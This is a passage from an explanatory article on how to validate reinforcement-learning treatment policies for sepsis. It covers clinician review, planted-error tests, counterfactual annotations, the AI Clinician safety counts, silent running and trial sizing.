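| 4. Review | Clinicians judge relationships and cases without seeing performance scores | Review tested, hiding the scores inferred |
| 5. Measure | Researchers plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch | Tested for single recommendations, inferred for treatment effects |
| 6. Investigate | Researchers turn each suspicion into a question and answer it from the data | Tested on the AI Clinician |
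| 7. Repeat | The revised model goes to new patients and new reviewers | New patients tested, new reviewers inferred |
| 8. Score | Researchers count unsafe recommendations and estimate the policy's value, with clinicians' help for rare treatments | Tested on records and simulators |
| 9. Run silently | The policy runs on live data, but doctors do not see its advice | Inferred |
| 10. Trial | Chance decides which patients' doctors receive the advice | Standard for drugs |

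### Before fitting

Clinicians consider one decision at a time, such as whether to start a vasopressor, and list everything that would influence it. Researchers then mark each item as available at the time of the decision, recorded only later, or absent. Fluid lost through the skin and breath, for example, is absent because nobody can record it electronically. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* (2021) warns that a system may therefore recommend more fluid when the clinician can see that the patient already has too much.

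People who know the disease have to do this step. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) advises researchers always to ask expert clinicians whether the state seems reasonable for the decision or lacks something important.

The list should also include treatments. When Gottesman and colleagues limited an algorithm to deciding when to intubate patients, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

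Next, clinicians write down the effect they expect from each treatment, with its direction, rough size and basis. For example, they might expect a vasopressor to raise blood pressure within half an hour, based on physiology. The entry for the effect of early vasopressors on survival might be "unknown". A reviewer who later objects to the model's estimate should not be able to change that entry. Even a rough expectation can be useful. In the 2018 study, policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure, which contradicts the expectation that they need treatment.

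### Review without scores

Before asking clinicians to review a model, researchers should check that it produces similar recommendations when they fit it again. Gottesman and colleagues grouped sepsis patients into 100 clusters and repeated the clustering four times from different random starts. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Clinicians who reviewed one of these policies would have spent most of their effort on recommendations that another run would not have produced.

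Reviewers then see the relationships, the number of patients behind each, and selected roll-outs, but no performance scores. A hidden confounder can produce both a wrong relationship and a high score, so a reviewer who knows the score may drop a sound objection. Each reviewer records a verdict and a reason before any discussion. The researchers keep a record of disagreements, because forcing a consensus would hide which relationships are in dispute.

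The cases should include some where the policy and the doctors agree, or reviewers will learn to object to everything. Nagendran and colleagues used 24 patient scenarios in their 2023 experiment with the AI Clinician. Experts chose 12 of them to cover several situations, including some where the system's doses of both drugs were similar to the doctors' and some where only one dose was.

### Planted errors

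Suppose 10 of a model's 100 relationships are wrong, and a reviewer flags 70% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. She flags 7 wrong relationships and 18 right ones, so only 7 of her 25 flags are correct. A second reviewer who is equally good and judges independently changes the result as follows:

| Rule | Wrong relationships flagged | Right relationships flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
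|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 7 | 18 | 28% |
| Both reviewers must agree | 4.9 | 3.6 | 58% |
| Either reviewer is enough | 9.1 | 32.4 | 22% |

Combining reviewers would help less if they shared beliefs. The better rule depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only prompts someone to query the data, a false alarm does little harm, so one objection should be enough. Removing a relationship from the model is more serious, so it makes sense to require agreement.

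Researchers can estimate a reviewer's detection rate by planting errors. They might add 20 altered relationships to the 100 real ones and tell reviewers that some are false, but not which. If a reviewer catches 14 of the 20, her estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. If her flags also lead to 7 confirmed errors among the real relationships, the model probably had about 7/0.7 = 10 errors, of which 3 remain. The interval for her detection rate gives a range of 8 to 15 for the total.

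The share of correct flags in such a test is misleading because the planted errors raise it. With them included, 21 of her 39 flags (54%) are correct, but the share among the model's own relationships is still 28%. Researchers should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately. To measure false alarms, they need relationships that trials or physiology have already settled, because a flag on any other relationship might be right.

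The estimate is also too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. For example, almost any doctor would notice a model in which insulin appears to raise glucose. A more realistic method is to delete a recorded covariate that influenced treatment, such as recent surgery, and refit the model. Relationships that change markedly become the planted errors, and the deleted covariate is the correct answer when reviewers have to name what is missing. This works only if the remaining covariates do not carry the same information. Otherwise, the relationships would hardly change. After the review, researchers must go back to the unaltered model.

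### Revising without copying the reviewers

Some suspicions are easy to test. If reviewers think that a model discharges patients too early, researchers can compare simulated and recorded lengths of stay, as Ji and colleagues did. If reviewers name a missing covariate, researchers can add it or classify a sample of charts by hand. When the records cannot settle a suspicion, the policy should give no advice where its recommendation depends on the disputed relationship.

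Accepting every objection without a test can make a model worse. In the example, suppose researchers change all 25 flagged relationships to what the reviewer expects. This fixes 7 errors but introduces 18, so the model has 21 errors instead of 10, even though the reviewer now agrees with all 100 relationships. Suppose researchers instead test each flag and change only the relationships that the tests confirm are wrong. If the tests confirm 80% of the real errors and 10% of the false alarms, the model has about 6 errors.

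Agreement with reviewers is therefore a poor measure of progress, as Gennatas and colleagues' experiment with removing rules also suggested. New reviewers should come from another hospital or specialty, so they are less likely to share the first group's beliefs. Researchers should also keep the original model and log every change with the evidence for it.

Reusing held-out patients to choose between revisions can also make a model look better than it is. If researchers test 20 equally good revisions on the same patients and keep the one with the best score, luck will tend to inflate that score. With independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points, the chosen revision would appear about 3.7 points better than it is, on average. Researchers should therefore keep a final group of patients unused until the revisions are complete.

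### Asking clinicians about treatments not given

Off-policy evaluation is least reliable where doctors rarely gave the treatment that a policy recommends. To make up for the missing data, Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, propose asking clinicians to read about a recorded patient and estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. They call this estimate a *counterfactual annotation*.

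Adding annotations to the data as if they were extra patients gives wrong results. In Tang and Wiens's example, half of all patients have a reward of 1 and half have 0, whatever the treatment, so every policy is worth 0.5. Suppose the data contain one patient of each kind, and a clinician annotates the first. There now appear to be two patients with a reward of 1 and one with 0, so the estimate rises to 2/3. Tang and Wiens avoid this by giving each real patient a total weight of 1, shared between the recorded outcome and the annotations. With equal shares and an annotation for every other treatment, a patient contributes

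π_e(a | s) × r + Σ π_e(ã | s) × g(ã)

Here a is the treatment given and r is the recorded reward. The sum runs over the other treatments ã, and g(ã) is the clinician's estimate for each.

Annotations could even correct for a hidden confounder. In the example with hidden severity, 335 of the 500 treated patients recovered. A clinician who knew how ill the 500 untreated patients had looked could estimate that treatment would have led to recovery in 60% of the 100 severe cases and 95% of the 400 mild ones, a total of 440 patients. Adding the 335 gives the correct estimate for treating everyone, 775 recoveries out of 1,000. If she knew only the recorded state and relied on the 67% recovery rate among treated patients, the estimate would still be 67%.

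Tang and Wiens tested their method on Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, with 50 datasets of 1,000 patients each:

| Method | Typical error in a policy's value | Correctly judged better or worse than the behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 76.5% |
| Annotations added as extra patients | 0.128 | 50.0% |
| Weighted, perfect annotations | 0.013 | 95.7% |
| Weighted, annotations assume usual care afterwards | 0.070 | 86.8% |
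| The same, with a correction | 0.028 | 90.1% |

A perfect annotation has to predict the patient's outcome if doctors change the treatment now and follow the new policy from then on. Tang and Wiens concede that clinicians may be unable to predict this. It is more realistic to assume that doctors provide usual care after the change, but annotations made this way need a correction, which Tang and Wiens compute from a patient model built from the same records. Any hidden confounder in those records could therefore bias the correction.

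A computer generated the annotations in these tests, and Tang and Wiens acknowledge that it is unclear how well people can make such estimates. Full annotation would also be a lot of work. With 25 treatments and 14 steps, 1,000 patients would require 336,000 estimates. However, annotators do not need to see the policy, which makes them less likely to simply confirm or reject its advice. Tang and Wiens recommend annotation only for policies that have passed all checks on past data.

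*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that imperfect annotations can give worse results than no annotations. It compares three ways of adding annotations to a doubly robust estimate. The safest uses annotations only in the model that predicts rewards, then corrects that model's errors with real outcomes. Biased annotations do not bias this estimate if the probabilities of the doctors' choices are known.

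However, this protection comes at a price when a confounder is hidden. Suppose the clinician's annotations lead to a predicted recovery rate of m under treatment. Since doctors treated half of the patients, each treated patient has a weight of 2, and the estimate for treating everyone is

m + 2 × (335 − 500m) / 1,000 = 0.67

The prediction m cancels out, so the result is 67% no matter how much the clinician knows. The method protects against bad annotators by relying on the recorded outcomes, which are confounded here. Researchers have to decide whether to trust the clinicians or the records more, and a large difference between the two methods would be a reason to look for a missing covariate.

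Researchers have also tried language models as cheap annotators. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used five models to predict blood potassium or sodium after a different dose, then converted each prediction into a reward with a fixed formula. The annotations usually improved estimates when the new policy differed greatly from past practice, but the gains levelled off as the number of annotations grew. The study tested single decisions with a reward based on one laboratory value. A language model has general medical knowledge, but its input is the same incomplete record, which doesn't show how ill the patient looked.

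Annotations from a biased source can improve an estimate at first, then make it worse as more are added. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) derives the point where this happens for single decisions. Suppose doctors gave a treatment to 10% of similar patients, the data contain 10 such cases, and half of them recovered. If annotators overestimate recovery by 20 percentage points, the simplest version of the formula puts the best number of annotations at about 4. With 13 or more, the estimate is worse than with none. If the bias is 10 points or less, every additional annotation helps. Compared with using no annotations, choosing them this way reduced mean squared error by 21% in a synthetic clinical test and 11% in an education test.

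### The safety study of the AI Clinician

A policy's estimated value can look good even if some of its recommendations are dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, therefore tested the AI Clinician against four unsafe actions, which they had defined from expert opinion and the literature. They followed AMLAS, a method from safety engineering that turns each hazard into a requirement for the system. Their 984,269 decision points came from MIMIC-III:

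| Unsafe action | Situations where it could occur | Share in which clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite very low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

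In every situation except the third, the AI Clinician recommended the unsafe action significantly less often than clinicians took it. Festor and colleagues then trained a new version with a penalty of 30 reward points for each unsafe action. Clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions in total, while the original system recommended 20,079 and the new version recommended 18,929, or 12% fewer than the clinicians.

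The comparison with doctors favours the system less than it appears to, because some of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions were probably deliberate. They tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, perhaps because these patients were otherwise fairly well. They may also deliberately raise blood pressure after some brain haemorrhages. Festor and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and add that the data probably still included some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had left untreated.

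The estimated values in the study are hard to believe. The original policy scored 99.5, the safer one 90 and the clinicians 0. If the rewards still ran from −100 to +100, as in 2018, these scores would mean that almost no patients died under the original policy and about half died under the clinicians' treatment. So the scores are poor evidence that the penalty left the policy's performance intact.

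Counting unsafe actions is still a useful test, and it does not depend on off-policy evaluation. The first action in the table is the kind of undertreatment that hidden severity tends to cause. But a penalty corrects only the recommendations that clinicians thought to forbid. The false relationship behind them remains in the records and may still affect the policy elsewhere, so researchers should investigate the cause of an unsafe recommendation before penalising it.

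### Silent running and trials

In silent running, the policy receives live hospital data and researchers store its recommendations, but doctors treat patients as usual. This can reveal laboratory results that arrive too late, features that the hospital no longer records, and unsafe recommendations for current patients. Like testing on held-out data, it cannot show whether the policy would help, because in both cases doctors choose the treatments.

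Silent running lets researchers collect what the old records lack, including the doctors' reasons, which Zhang and colleagues could not find in progress notes. Researchers can ask the doctor at the time how ill the patient looks and why she chose the treatment. Even a few hundred answers would show whether doctors treat severely ill patients much more often than mildly ill ones.

Two sepsis warning systems show why a model also needs testing in use. According to the 2025 review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, independent researchers found that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model detected only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alarms were correct. A study of another system, TREWS, covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did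 not. But clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so hidden differences between the patients could explain part of this gap, even though the researchers collected the data prospectively.

Both systems raise alarms but do not choose treatments. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review, finds that most of the evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment in sepsis is still retrospective. According to the review, decision support is appropriate at this stage, but stronger evidence is needed before any system acts without supervision. Festor and colleagues described the 2018 AI Clinician as a proof of concept that nobody should use as it was. The results for medDreamer and Rhee's stroke policy are retrospective too.

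The last step is a randomised trial. According to the 2026 review, recent trials have not settled whether liberal or restrictive early fluid treatment is better in sepsis, so randomising patients is easier to justify. Researchers should also compare the policy with simple rules and ordinary supervised learning. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) recommends these comparisons, as well as identifying the groups of patients who might benefit most.

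Such a trial needs about 1,470 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%. If doctors ignore the advice for half of the patients who would have benefited, the difference shrinks to 2.5 percentage points and the trial needs about 5,950 patients per group. The result applies only to the version of the policy that the doctors used, so if researchers later refit the model to new records, they have to repeat at least the review, the safety counts and the silent run.
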